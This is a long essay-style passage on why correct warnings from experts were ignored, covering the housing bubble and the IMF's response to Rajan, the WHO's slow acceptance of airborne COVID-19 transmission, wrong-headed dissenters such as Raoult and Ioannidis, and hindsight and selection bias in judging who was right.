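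Even with proof that lenders were behaving badly, economists could still have disagreed about whether houses were overpriced. Gerardi and colleagues point out that one economist could argue that easy loans were pushing prices to unsustainable levels, and another could reply that easier borrowing usually brings prices closer to their proper value. Gramlich's warning still justified closer supervision of lenders, whatever happened to prices.

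Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave his warning in August 2005 at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, in front of many of the world's leading central bankers. In *The Greenspan Era* (2005), Rajan argued that investment managers had a reason to take *tail risks*, which are small chances of very large losses, because their pay rose steeply when they did well and fell only mildly when they did badly. For example, a manager could collect fees for guaranteeing other people's debts and appear to perform very well until the debtors defaulted.

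Suppose a guarantee earns 2% a year but has a 5% chance each year of losing 50%. On average it loses 0.6% a year. Yet about 60% of managers who sell such guarantees will get through ten years without a loss, and their clients will probably think they are good at their jobs.

Rajan thought two other things made this worse. Managers copied one another, since losing money alongside everyone else wouldn't get them fired. And banks, which had supplied cash to the markets in past crises, now relied on those markets to offset their own risks, so they might not be able to help next time. He saw a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and admitted that nobody would know whether the worry was serious until something tested the system. His argument did not depend on house prices being too high.

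Few people forecast that a housing collapse would bring down financial institutions. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Early Analysis and Diagnosis of Factors Leading to the Crisis*, which sorts warnings made up to 2006 by what they claimed, names only two people from outside the IMF who made this forecast, the investor Michael Burry and the economist Nouriel Roubini. The list includes only warnings that turned out to be right, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such warnings are wrong.

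### How the Federal Reserve answered

The Fed's leaders heard these arguments and disagreed. According to Baker, Greenspan told Congress in July 2002 that real changes in supply and demand explained higher house prices. Baker noted that people had said much the same about share prices before they crashed. In 2004 two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that there was no housing bubble. They argued that lower interest rates and population trends could explain the rise, and that the usual price indices counted improvements in the quality of houses as price increases.

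Rajan got a formal reply on the day he spoke. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Fed governor Donald Kohn (2005) defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the belief that private interest and new technology generally make the financial system work better if the wider economy is stable. Few junior analysts could expect a governor to prepare a written answer to their worries. Rajan's status therefore got him a hearing, but his audience still trusted the markets.

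Baker, who had less standing, disputed a study by Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies that had found the housing market sound (*An Analysis of The Harvard Center's Case Against the Housing Bubble*, 2003). Harvard's name may have helped its side, but it also had reasonable arguments. For example, household incomes had risen almost as fast as house prices between 1991 and 2001. Shiller, who was far better known, made a similar case to Baker's and did not change policy either. This suggests that a status discount was at most a small part of the problem.

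### What the IMF did with Rajan's warning

More evidence survives about the IMF because its internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, investigated. The office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers 2004 to 2007. The evaluators examined whether the IMF had noticed the growing dangers and told governments about them, and did not fault it for failing to predict the crisis or its date.

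Rajan held one of the IMF's top posts, the IMF put his speech on its website, and he repeated his argument elsewhere. But the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that nobody followed it up and that it had no influence on the IMF's work programme or main publications. The staff's most common explanation was that the danger had seemed improbable, because most of them saw financial markets as inherently stable. Some said that colleagues resented Rajan for taking the lead on a subject they considered theirs. The evaluators concluded that it was unclear who was responsible for acting on his concerns.

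Others at the IMF were worried too. In spring 2005 a member of its board said the staff's favourable assessment described "the calm before the storm". One of the IMF's two flagship publications, the *Global Financial Stability Report*, mentioned many of the right risks but did not estimate how much damage they could do. The other, the *World Economic Outlook*, was more optimistic and dominated the IMF's public message. In April 2006, eight months after Rajan had warned against taking comfort from a long calm, both publications played down the spread of unconventional mortgages, partly because few borrowers had defaulted in the past.

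The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blamed *groupthink*, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its basic assumptions unchallenged. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed crises were unlikely in rich countries with sophisticated markets. They undervalued colleagues who specialised in finance, and departments rarely shared what they knew. Several senior staff said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while people who went along with the consensus faced no penalty when it proved wrong. The office's *Area Department Survey of Staff* reports that just under half the economists in one department agreed in October 2009 that their ideas were "considered and listened to".

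Status mattered at the IMF mainly because it made reassurance more believable. The evaluators found that staff were "sometimes in awe of" the reputation and expertise of the big central banks, which had more data and many highly qualified economists. Staff working on the United States reported no overt pressure to change their message, but they deferred to the Fed much as local editors had deferred to The New York Times on Iraq. Rajan was senior within the IMF, but he was disagreeing with Greenspan, who was probably the most admired central banker in the world at the time.

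IMF staff disputed part of this in a response published with the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011) report. They said "groupthink" described the failure as much as it explained it. In their view, staff had arguably considered the contrarian arguments, weighed them against a much larger body of mainstream evidence and got the answer wrong. Most financial experts of every background had also missed the crisis. Staff also objected to the recommendation to emphasise risks more often, because officials might then recite dangers as a formality and raise more false alarms.

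The staff have a point about groupthink, because the evaluators interviewed people after the crash, and anyone who had kept quiet would rather blame the culture than their own judgement. But the lack of follow-up is harder to excuse. Even if Rajan's colleagues thought a meltdown had only a 5% chance, that was enough to justify having a few people spend several months finding out which banks were exposed.

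### The case for the majority

Gerardi and colleagues offer the best defence of the economists who did not see a crash coming. They reviewed research from the boom, mainly from 2004 to 2006, and found that few economists firmly predicted a collapse, some firmly denied there was a bubble, and most would not commit themselves. The three reviewers worked for the Federal Reserve, which had its own reputation to protect, but they set out each side's reasoning in enough detail for readers to judge it.

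The most widely cited case against a bubble came from Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai in 2005. They pointed out that comparing house prices with rents is misleading without accounting for the yearly cost of owning a home, including interest, tax and maintenance. Suppose a house would rent for $12,000 a year. If owning costs 6% of the price each year, a fair price is $200,000, because owning then costs the same as renting. If interest rates fall and owning costs 5%, the fair price rises to $240,000 although the rent is the same. A widening gap between prices and rents is therefore not proof of a bubble.

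However, an owner also expects the house to gain value, which reduces the expected cost of owning it. If buyers come to expect an extra 1% a year, the cost drops from 5% to 4% and they will pay $300,000. That price is sensible only if they are right about future growth; otherwise it is a bubble. Himmelberg and his co-authors assumed that people expected the average growth of the previous 25 years. Case and Shiller had asked buyers what growth they expected, and the answers were far higher.

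Baker also had a good answer on interest rates. He argued that the relevant rate was the one after inflation, which was not much lower in 2002 than in the mid-1990s, and that if low rates were holding prices up, prices would drop when rates rose. His opponents replied that many families borrow as much as their monthly income allows, so the rate before inflation matters as well. The New York Fed's economists calculated that between 1990 and 2003, falling rates had more than doubled the mortgage a typical family could get.

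Economists also had a general reason to doubt anyone who claimed to know that prices would fall. If a fall were obvious, investors could make huge profits by betting on it, and their bets would bring prices down at once. Gerardi and colleagues write that Paulson and Pellegrini's logic would have earned "a zero on an undergraduate finance exam". Some other pessimists also reasoned badly. Paul Krugman, an economist and New York Times columnist, argued in 2005 that bubbles form on the crowded coasts, where it is hard to build. But the markets that most resembled a bubble turned out to be Phoenix and Las Vegas, which are surrounded by open land.

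Baker and Merling (2016) argue in *The Housing Bubble* that the bubble was easy to recognise, because rents had barely outpaced inflation and many homes were vacant. That claim is too strong. Baker's original evidence made a large fall in house prices a serious possibility, but it did not show when the fall would come, and competent researchers had other explanations for the same figures.

Still, uncertainty about prices was a poor reason to do nothing. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that investors in 2006 understood that subprime loans would lose a lot of money if house prices fell. A bank that knows a fall would ruin it can hold more capital or ask borrowers for bigger deposits without being sure that one is coming. The three economists recommend much the same, writing that a sound institution must be able to survive a 30% fall even if no plausible model predicts one. Their paper gives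 reason to excuse most economists for not forecasting the crash, but little reason to excuse the banks and regulators who failed to prepare for one.

### Did the people selling mortgage bonds believe in them?

Better warnings would not have helped if the people who turned mortgages into bonds already knew that housing would collapse. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether they knew by looking at how midlevel managers in the business bought and sold their own homes from 2004 to 2006. Anyone who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least to put off buying a bigger house.

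On average the managers did neither, and some groups were especially aggressive in putting more of their own money into housing. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found little evidence that the managers did better than comparison groups with no special knowledge. Real estate lawyers did better than the managers.

The study is limited because people choose homes for schools and commutes as well as profit, and midlevel managers may not have known what their bosses knew. It is still fairly strong evidence against the idea that Wall Street was full of people who saw the crash coming and kept quiet. It is weaker evidence against Rajan's argument about pay, since well-paid people can easily avoid asking awkward questions about the source of their bonuses. If most people on Wall Street were sincere, the warnings failed mainly because the people who mattered did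 not believe them, and protecting whistleblowers would not have fixed that.

### What being early costs

Even someone who believed Baker in 2002 might have regretted acting on his advice. Suppose a family sells its house for 100 when it hears a warning, and prices then rise 7% a year until the peak and fall 30% afterwards, roughly as they did in the actual boom and bust. If we ignore rent, interest and moving costs, how much the family gains or loses by selling depends on how early the warning comes.

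| Warning comes before the peak by | Price at the peak | Price after the fall | Was selling at 100 worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 114 | 80 | Yes, by 20 |
| 3 years | 123 | 86 | Yes, by 14 |
| 4 years | 131 | 92 | Yes, by 8 |
| 6 years | 150 | 105 | No, by 5 |

A family that sells its house three years early ends up better off, but the house first rises 23% in price. If the warning comes more than about five years early, selling never leaves the family better off, even though the crash happens as predicted.

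Professional investors have less time, because their clients can leave. A fund with $100 million might spend $8 million a year on mortgage-default insurance that will pay $80 million in a crash. If it starts in the year of the crash, it makes $72 million. If it starts three years earlier, it pays four premiums and still makes $48 million. But it must first report three years of losses while its rivals make money, and if its clients withdraw after two of those years, it has lost $16 million and collects nothing. This is one reason bets against a bubble may fail to stop it, even when some investors can see it.

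People who warn early also lose credibility. Gerardi and colleagues note that many economists who argued forcefully that there was a bubble did so years before the peak, so fewer people took them seriously later. Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose an official in 2002 thinks there is a 50% chance of a bubble, and that a bubble has a 25% chance of bursting in any year. After three years without a crash, the official should lower the chance of a bubble to about 30%, not to zero. The gap between prices and rents also widened over those three years, which should have pushed the estimate back up.

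Timing matters much less for some precautions. Regulators could have required a 20% deposit in 2002 or 2005 without knowing when prices would turn. The drawback is that this rule would have kept some families from buying during the boom. But in the example above, a family that bought three years before the peak with a 20% deposit would have owed at most 80 on a house worth 86 after the fall, while with no deposit it could have owed 100.

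### What a usable warning states

Officials from several member countries told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that the IMF had named many of the right risks, but in a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization". Officials can do little with such a list. A usable warning explains how the harm would come about, gives an indicator to watch and a range of dates, and should also include an estimate of how bad the harm would be. The best-known housing warnings did well on mechanisms and indicators but badly on dates.

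| Warning | Mechanism | Indicator | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2002 | Buyers are paying for expected gains that will not last | Prices relative to rents, and empty rental homes | A slowdown within months, which was years too early |
| Case and Shiller, 2003 | Excitement spreads by word of mouth | How fast buyers expect prices to rise | None |
| Rajan, 2005 | Pay rewards hidden risk, and banks may run short of cash in a crisis | Growth in default insurance, and the volatility of bank earnings | None |
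| Paulson and Pellegrini | Prices return to their old trend | Prices after inflation, compared with the trend | "At some point" |

Officials can use the mechanism to judge which response could help. Larger deposits make sense if prices are too high, but they do little about deceptive loans or guarantees sold by an investment fund. With an indicator, people who disagree about the future can agree on when to reconsider the warning. Baker might have said, for example, that he would become more worried if prices rose another 10% relative to rents, and less worried if rents caught up.

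Nobody in 2002 could have known which year the crash would come, but a forecast can cover a range of years. Baker could have put the chance of a national fall in house prices of more than 10% at 15% in any given year, or about 56% over five years. That forecast would have allowed for several more years of rising prices, so officials would have had no reason to dismiss it in 2004. It would also have had an end date, after which anyone could check it.

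Rajan's warning is harder to put in this form, because he thought a meltdown was unlikely in any given year and that calm years proved very little. He could instead have proposed a test in which supervisors asked each large bank how it would pay its debts if other lenders refused to renew its short-term loans for a month. The IMF could not have done this alone, because national supervisors resisted sharing data on the most important banks, as IMF staff complained in their response to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

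## Early COVID-19 warnings and the burden of proof

A warning about house prices could come years early and still be useful, but officials have much less time to act in an epidemic. If infections double every five days, waiting a month for better evidence leads to 64 times as many infections. How long officials wait depends on the *burden of proof*: who has to supply the evidence, how strong it must be, and what everyone does in the meantime.

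Officials mishandled several correct warnings early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Police in Wuhan silenced a doctor. American regulators told a laboratory not to run the tests that would have shown the virus was spreading. The World Health Organization listened to scientists who thought the virus was airborne, then rejected their view.

### Wuhan and Taiwan

Doctors in Wuhan quickly spotted unusual clusters of pneumonia in December 2019, according to the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), an international review that the WHO set up at its members' request. On 30 December Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from a seafood market had SARS, a coronavirus disease that had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. He soon added that the exact type of coronavirus was still uncertain. On 3 January the police made him sign a statement admitting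 he had made false comments. He later caught the virus and died in February.

Li was wrong that the disease was SARS but right that a dangerous relative of SARS was infecting people. The police treated his small error as if it made the whole warning false.

The rumour had already spread outside China. *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), an alert from ProMED, which emails outbreak reports to health workers around the world, relayed Chinese press accounts that hospitals had isolated the patients and that nobody could yet say whether they had SARS.

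On 31 December Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO, which does not admit Taiwan as a member because China claims the island. Lee's *Chen reveals Taiwan's e-mail to WHO* quotes the email, which said that news sources reported "at least seven atypical pneumonia cases" in Wuhan. It said the local authorities had told the media that the cases were "believed not SARS", but the samples were "still under examination, and cases have been isolated for treatment". Taiwan asked the WHO for any relevant information.

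Taiwan and the United States later accused the WHO of ignoring a warning that the disease spread between people, The Hindu reported. The WHO replied that Taiwan's email did not mention such spread. Taiwan's health minister, Chen Shih-chung, told Taipei Times (2020) that any public health expert would know why a hospital isolates patients, and that Taiwan could not assert human-to-human spread when it had no confirmed cases of its own. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare added that people in China commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS.

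Taiwan's email did not explicitly mention spread between people, as the WHO said, but Taiwan was right that the email hinted at it. The hint was weak, because hospitals isolate patients with unexplained pneumonia before they know whether it is contagious. That evening the Chinese authorities sent Taiwan an announcement reporting 27 cases and no obvious spread between people, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019). Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO is a real handicap, but this email is poor evidence of a status discount, since it contained little that ProMED had not already published. Taiwan could have made the email more useful by stating the inference openly and asking whether any hospital staff had fallen ill.

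The bigger delays came later. The Independent Panel thought the WHO should have declared an international emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did, according to Common Dreams (2021). With infections doubling every five days, they would have roughly tripled in that time. Most countries then did little until March, and the panel called February "a lost month". Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) reports that the panel wanted the WHO to have the power to send investigators quickly and publish their findings without delay. The panel's two leaders wrote in *No time to gamble* (The Independent Panel, 2024) that reform was too slow to make COVID-19 the last pandemic of its kind. Amended international health rules took effect in September 2025, but they added an alert level above the existing one. A lower level would be more useful for early warnings,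 because the WHO could use it while the evidence was still limited.

### Seattle and the "Red Dawn" emails

Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor at the University of Washington, could check whether the virus was spreading in Seattle because her team ran the Seattle Flu Study, which had been collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms for months. After doctors found the first American case nearby in January 2020, she asked to test the swabs for the new virus. The New York Times reported that March that state and federal officials refused because the participants had agreed only to flu research and the laboratory was not certified to give results to patients.

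These are sensible rules in normal times, since a bad laboratory could tell infected people they are healthy. But officials were also reassured by the lack of local cases, while federal criteria restricted testing mostly to people who had been to China or met a known patient. Testing so few other people would reveal almost no local spread even if the virus was spreading. On 25 February Chu's team tested some swabs without permission and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled. Officials had in effect required proof of local spread while blocking the easiest way to get it. They might have let the team test anonymous swabs and report only how many were positive.

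Carter Mecher, a senior medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had better connections. He had helped write the government's pandemic plans in the 2000s. On 28 January he wrote to "Red Dawn", an email chain of health experts inside and outside government, "Any way you cut it, this is going to be bad." Over the following weeks he argued for closing schools early and used an outbreak on a cruise ship to estimate how dangerous the virus was. The federal government did not advise Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people until 16 March.

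Some senior health officials received these emails, but nobody had to answer them or decide anything by a deadline. Mecher's department was not in charge of the response. Newspapers published the emails, which are impressive to read now, because they were right. Other officials probably sent reassuring emails that nobody has published.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

The longest dispute was about how the virus travels. People breathe out particles of many sizes. Large droplets soon fall, so if they carry most of the infection, people can protect themselves by keeping a metre or two apart and washing their hands. *Aerosols* are particles small enough to float and build up in a closed room. If they carry the infection, open windows, air filters and close-fitting masks matter more.

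The WHO favoured the view that COVID-19 spread by droplets from the start. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) recounts that its director-general called the virus airborne at a press conference on 11 February 2020, then apologised for using "the military word". In its work on biological weapons, the WHO assumes that an unknown respiratory germ is airborne until firm evidence shows otherwise, but for this outbreak it assumed the opposite. On 28 March it posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", and called claims that it was misinformation.

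Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Australia who studies airborne particles, organised a petition to the WHO from 36 experts. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission*, by Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, describes the WHO's response. Morawska emailed the petition on 1 April, and a WHO official phoned her within an hour. Two days later the group had a call with WHO staff and several outside experts, who seemed to the petitioners to be trying to undermine them. On 16 April the WHO replied in writing that airborne spread was "predominantly opportunistic" and mainly limited to medical procedures that generate aerosols, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat.

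Scientific journals were no more receptive. Morawska and a Chinese colleague had already submitted an article on the subject to two leading journals. One editor rejected it on 1 April on the grounds that the authorities already acknowledged the possibility of airborne spread. The WHO had publicly denied that possibility four days earlier. Two more journals rejected a longer version of the petition. In June, a reviewer for one of them argued that cases were falling in many countries that had taken no precautions against airborne spread, which gave "reasonable assurance" that the virus spread mainly by contact and perhaps by large droplets. This reasoning was weak because people in those countries had spent months avoiding one another, which also reduces airborne infection.

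The letter, by Morawska and Donald Milton, an American specialist in respiratory infections, finally appeared on 6 July. Including the two of them, 239 scientists in 32 countries had signed it, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*. It attracted worldwide attention, and the next day the WHO acknowledged "evidence emerging" of airborne spread.

### A mistake about size

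The WHO's new scientific brief, published on 9 July, still drew the line between droplets and aerosols at 5 microns, or five thousandths of a millimetre. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues put the correct line at roughly 100 microns in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (2022).

Many of the particles between 5 and 100 microns wide that the WHO classed as falling droplets can float for a minute or more, and draughts can carry them further. In still air, the time a small particle takes to fall is inversely proportional to the square of its diameter. A 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall from mouth height. A 100-micron particle is 20 times as wide, so it falls about 400 times as fast and lands in roughly five seconds.

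Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced the mistake through decades of citations. The engineer William Wells worked out the 100-micron figure in 1934. Separate research on dusty workplaces found that only particles smaller than about 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lungs. Tuberculosis, the first important disease that modern specialists accepted as airborne, takes hold there. Later writers apparently confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. Randall and colleagues found no document that makes the confusion explicit, so this is partly an inference, but it fits the citations well.

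In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, argued that most infections spread by contact or by droplets sprayed at close range. He complained that he could not teach people to avoid contact while they believed the air was infected. Chapin found no evidence that airborne spread mattered for most common diseases, and concluded that doctors could discard the idea. For the next century, specialists mistakenly treated the fact that most infections happen at close range as proof of droplet spread, even though aerosols are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out.

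If the droplet and airborne theories both predict that people close to a patient will fall ill, such cases don't favor either theory. Outbreaks among people who were further apart are more informative. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (Greenhalgh, 2021) describes a March 2020 concert in Amsterdam after which 102 of 130 choir members developed symptoms. If such an outbreak is ten times as likely with airborne spread as without it, someone who had given airborne spread a 20% chance should raise it to about 71%. The true ratio could be lower, because singers also chat and share refreshments, but a few more outbreaks like this should have worried anyone who was sure of the droplet theory.

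### Experts in the wrong field

Morawska and her colleagues had strong reputations, but in fields to which the WHO's advisers gave little weight. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that most members of the WHO's expert group on infection control were hospital doctors trained in infectious diseases. Randall and colleagues note that the group had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission. Aerosol scientists were typically chemists and engineers. The IMF's macroeconomists had similarly undervalued their colleagues in finance.

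The committee's membership also influenced what counted as evidence. A review of airborne spread commissioned by the WHO had no aerosol scientists among its authors. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the review focused on whether anyone had captured live virus from the air. They point out that nobody had managed this for measles, chickenpox or tuberculosis, which doctors accept as airborne.

Status was only one possible reason for the WHO's resistance. Good masks were scarce in early 2020, better ventilation is expensive, and officials feared causing panic. They may also have been embarrassed. A health adviser to one government said privately that it needed an approach that would let it "save face". The WHO had begun one post with "FACT" in capital letters, which made it hard to retract. Sandman (2022), a risk communication expert, argues that people who sound too certain come to believe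 themselves and then find it harder to admit a mistake.

Much of this history comes from the scientists who won the argument. Morawska is an author of two of these accounts, and Greenhalgh has argued publicly that the virus is airborne. The letters and official documents they quote are good evidence of what the WHO did, but less reliable evidence of why. Greenhalgh writes that most of her opponents' views were "sincerely held". Nobody knows whether the same petition would have done better if it had come from 36 specialists in hospital infection.

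### How the WHO changed its position

The WHO took almost two years to state plainly that the virus was airborne.

| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The virus is "NOT airborne", except during certain medical procedures |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is one possible route, but nobody has demonstrated it from ordinary talking and breathing |
| March 2021 | Buildings need good ventilation, though the advice does not directly connect this with airborne spread |
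| April 2021 | Aerosols are important, but the WHO still avoids the word "airborne" |
| December 2021 | Airborne spread matters at both short and long range |

The WHO made most of these changes without publicising them. Many schools and workplaces therefore went on wiping surfaces and putting up plastic screens. In November 2022 its departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said, "We should have done it much earlier", and added that the evidence had been available. Her admission is better evidence of a mistake than anything the petitioners wrote, because she was a senior official of the organisation that had rejected them.

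Part of the dispute was about vocabulary. Many doctors used "airborne" only for infection over long distances, while physicists used it for anything people inhale. The WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) sets out terms that four other public health agencies also accepted. It replaces "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles" of every size, and defines "airborne transmission" as inhaling them at any distance. Morawska and Milton were in the group that agreed the terms, and Yuguo Li, who studies how air moves in buildings, co-chaired it. The members still disagreed on some important points, and the WHO put off any change to its advice on protective measures until after more research.

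### Who has to prove what

In April 2020 the WHO treated droplets as the default and expected the petitioners to prove an exception, when it could have compared the evidence for droplets with the evidence for aerosols. Yet a review that Jimenez and colleagues cite found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease. Airborne transmission of tuberculosis had needed much stronger proof, of a kind that takes far too long to gather in a pandemic. In a study published in 1962, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month became infected, and none did in a comparison group whose air had first passed under ultraviolet light.

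The demand for randomised trials caused a similar problem with masks. Greenhalgh thinks regulators were right to require trials of drugs and vaccines, because these can do more harm than the disease. Masks are much less likely to hurt anyone, so she argues that governments could have recommended them while the evidence was incomplete. A review early in the pandemic found 14 randomised trials of masks. Only one tested them on the general public, and it was not about COVID-19. The review accurately concluded that there was no firm evidence that masks work, but many people took this to mean that masks do not work.

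A Danish trial later in 2020 shows the difference. About 1.8% of the people whom researchers advised to wear masks became infected, compared with 2.1% of the others. The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit. A study that finds no effect is strong evidence of no effect only if it would probably have detected a real effect. This trial also tested only whether masks protect the wearer, not whether they protect other people.

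The right standard of proof also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Opening a classroom window wastes some heat if the virus is not airborne, but may prevent an outbreak if it is. Giving every nurse a high-grade mask is more expensive, and in March 2020 it could have left intensive care units short of masks. The WHO could have recommended open windows at once and kept a higher standard for scarce masks. Instead, it treated "is it airborne?" as a single question, so the cost of the most expensive precautions also delayed cheap ones such as opening windows.

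Japanese officials traced patients' past contacts to find out where they had caught the virus, and noticed that many outbreaks began in similar places. By March 2020 the government was telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact, without firmly stating how the virus spread. Japan had far fewer deaths than Western countries, though its border controls and long quarantines probably helped too.

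In June 2020 Quebec's public health director barred health workers from wearing N95 masks, which filter out aerosols, except during certain procedures. The nurses' union challenged the ban before a labour tribunal, which ruled in its favour in March 2021. Greenhalgh and colleagues quote a letter of protest from 109 health professionals, who wanted an estimate of how many infections the masks would prevent, to weigh against the headaches, fatigue and skin damage they can cause. It was reasonable to ask for that estimate, but much less reasonable to keep the masks from nurses until someone produced it, especially since the health minister had confirmed that there were enough of them.

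Morawska and her co-authors admit that there is no reliable way to calculate how many people died because of the delay in recognizing airborne spread. They argue more convincingly that the spring of 2020 was a bad time to be wrong, because governments were writing their rules and the public was forming its habits.

### Dissenters who were wrong

Many people who defied the consensus in 2020 were wrong, and several were more famous than Morawska. Didier Raoult, a celebrated French microbiologist, reported that March that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus quickly. His team compared 36 patients without randomly assigning treatment, and left out six treated patients, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. President Trump promoted the drug anyway. In a British trial with more than 4,700 hospital patients, 27% of those who received hydroxychloroquine died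 within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who did not. The journal retracted Raoult's paper in 2024.

Raoult's claim that hydroxychloroquine treated COVID-19 should have faced a heavier burden of proof than Morawska's warning about airborne spread, because the drug had known side effects and hospitals could test it quickly. The British RECOVERY trial tested it in about three months.

Other eminent scientists thought the danger was exaggerated. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, predicted in July 2020 that the American epidemic would end within four weeks with fewer than 170,000 deaths. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for exposing weak medical research, had written in March that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died. American deaths passed 10,000 in early April and a million in 2022. Ioannidis meant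 his figure as an illustration, not a forecast, but hardly anyone was immune, so there was little reason to expect the virus to stop at 1% without strong precautions.

In April a Stanford team that included Ioannidis tested 3,330 people in one California county for antibodies, which show past infection, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting the figures, the team estimated that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected. But the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be free of antibodies, so its true false-positive rate could have been as high as 1.7%. At that rate, 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 57 positives, so the team could not rule out that all 50 were false. Most later estimates of this death rate in rich countries before vaccination were between 0.5% and 1%.

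Officials who accepted such low estimates too readily would have dropped precautions that were saving lives. But reassuring claims also deserve consideration, because closing schools does harm and some feared pandemics never happen, as the United States found in 1976 after vaccinating more than 40 million people against swine flu. Ioannidis's most useful proposal was to test random samples of the population, which would have been cheap and worth doing whether or not he was right about the danger.

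## How to tell a well-founded warning from a lucky one

Books about ignored experts rarely include one who was wrong, because their authors usually start from a disaster and look for someone who predicted it. Knight Ridder, Dean Baker and Lidia Morawska became examples because events proved them right. Their cases show how a correct warning can go unheeded, but not how often minority warnings are correct. To estimate that, we would also have to count the people who defied the consensus and were wrong, as several famous scientists were about COVID-19.

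### What "they were right and ignored" proves

Many readers of these stories draw a lesson from them that runs roughly as follows.

1. These people warned of a danger, and the danger was real.
2. The institution ignored them.
3. It could have known at the time that they were right.
4. People like them are usually right.
5. Institutions should therefore heed people like them.

Case studies of ignored warnings are chosen because the warners were right and ignored, so nobody disputes those facts. Judging whether such people are usually right would also require the cases that were left out. Knowing the outcome makes it much harder to judge whether officials could have known at the time. The word "heed" is also vague, because heeding a warning could mean making a phone call or calling off a war.

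Roberta Wohlstetter described the problem of hindsight in her 1962 history of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She called the clues that pointed to the attack *signals*, and the irrelevant or contradictory information around them *noise*. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote. In September 1941, for example, American codebreakers intercepted a message from Tokyo asking its consulate in Honolulu to report where warships were moored in Pearl Harbor. But Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in other ports, and other clues suggested that Japan might attack the Soviet Union or South-East Asia, so the message was less damning then than it looks now.

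The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quotes that line in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave Israeli students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the description. Others also read that one of the outcomes had happened, though this was usually false. In one group, students not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those told the British had won gave it 57%. Telling students that an outcome had happened raised the average probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

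Asking people to ignore what they knew barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they had not heard the outcome, they still rated its likelihood 9.2 points too high. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who thought the British had won found the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" much more important than did students who thought the British had lost.

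Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect about a fifth as large as in the successful replication. Hindsight probably distorts how people judge old warnings, but nobody can say by how much in a particular case. The best protection is to read the evidence officials had at the time, including reports that contradicted the warning.

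Looking only at warnings that proved correct can mislead people even more. Imagine an agency that receives 1,000 warnings from outsiders, 20 of them correct. It acts on ten of the correct ones and ignores the other 990 warnings, of which about 1% are correct. A historian who later looks for people who were right and ignored will find ten, and might conclude that the agency should have listened to people like them, without counting the 980 ignored warnings that were wrong.

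Wrong warnings are also easier to forget. The economist Steven Levitt told the radio programme Freakonomics that people whose wild predictions come true keep reminding everyone, while nobody gains much by listing the failures. His mother predicted a stock market crash every year, was right twice in 15 years, and talked a lot about those two predictions.

The admirable traits of people who were right may be just as common among people who were wrong. Jerker Denrell, who studies how people learn from success, once heard that successful people were persistent and good at persuading others, but he thought these traits "were also necessary in order to fail spectacularly", according to Stanford GSB (2004). An outsider who writes to a regulator for five years may be another Harry Markopolos, but many cranks are just as persistent.

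### Why one famous success can mislead

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Christina Fang argue that having predicted one disaster can be a sign of poor judgement rather than a reason for trust. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and a Wall Street Journal survey that asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment.

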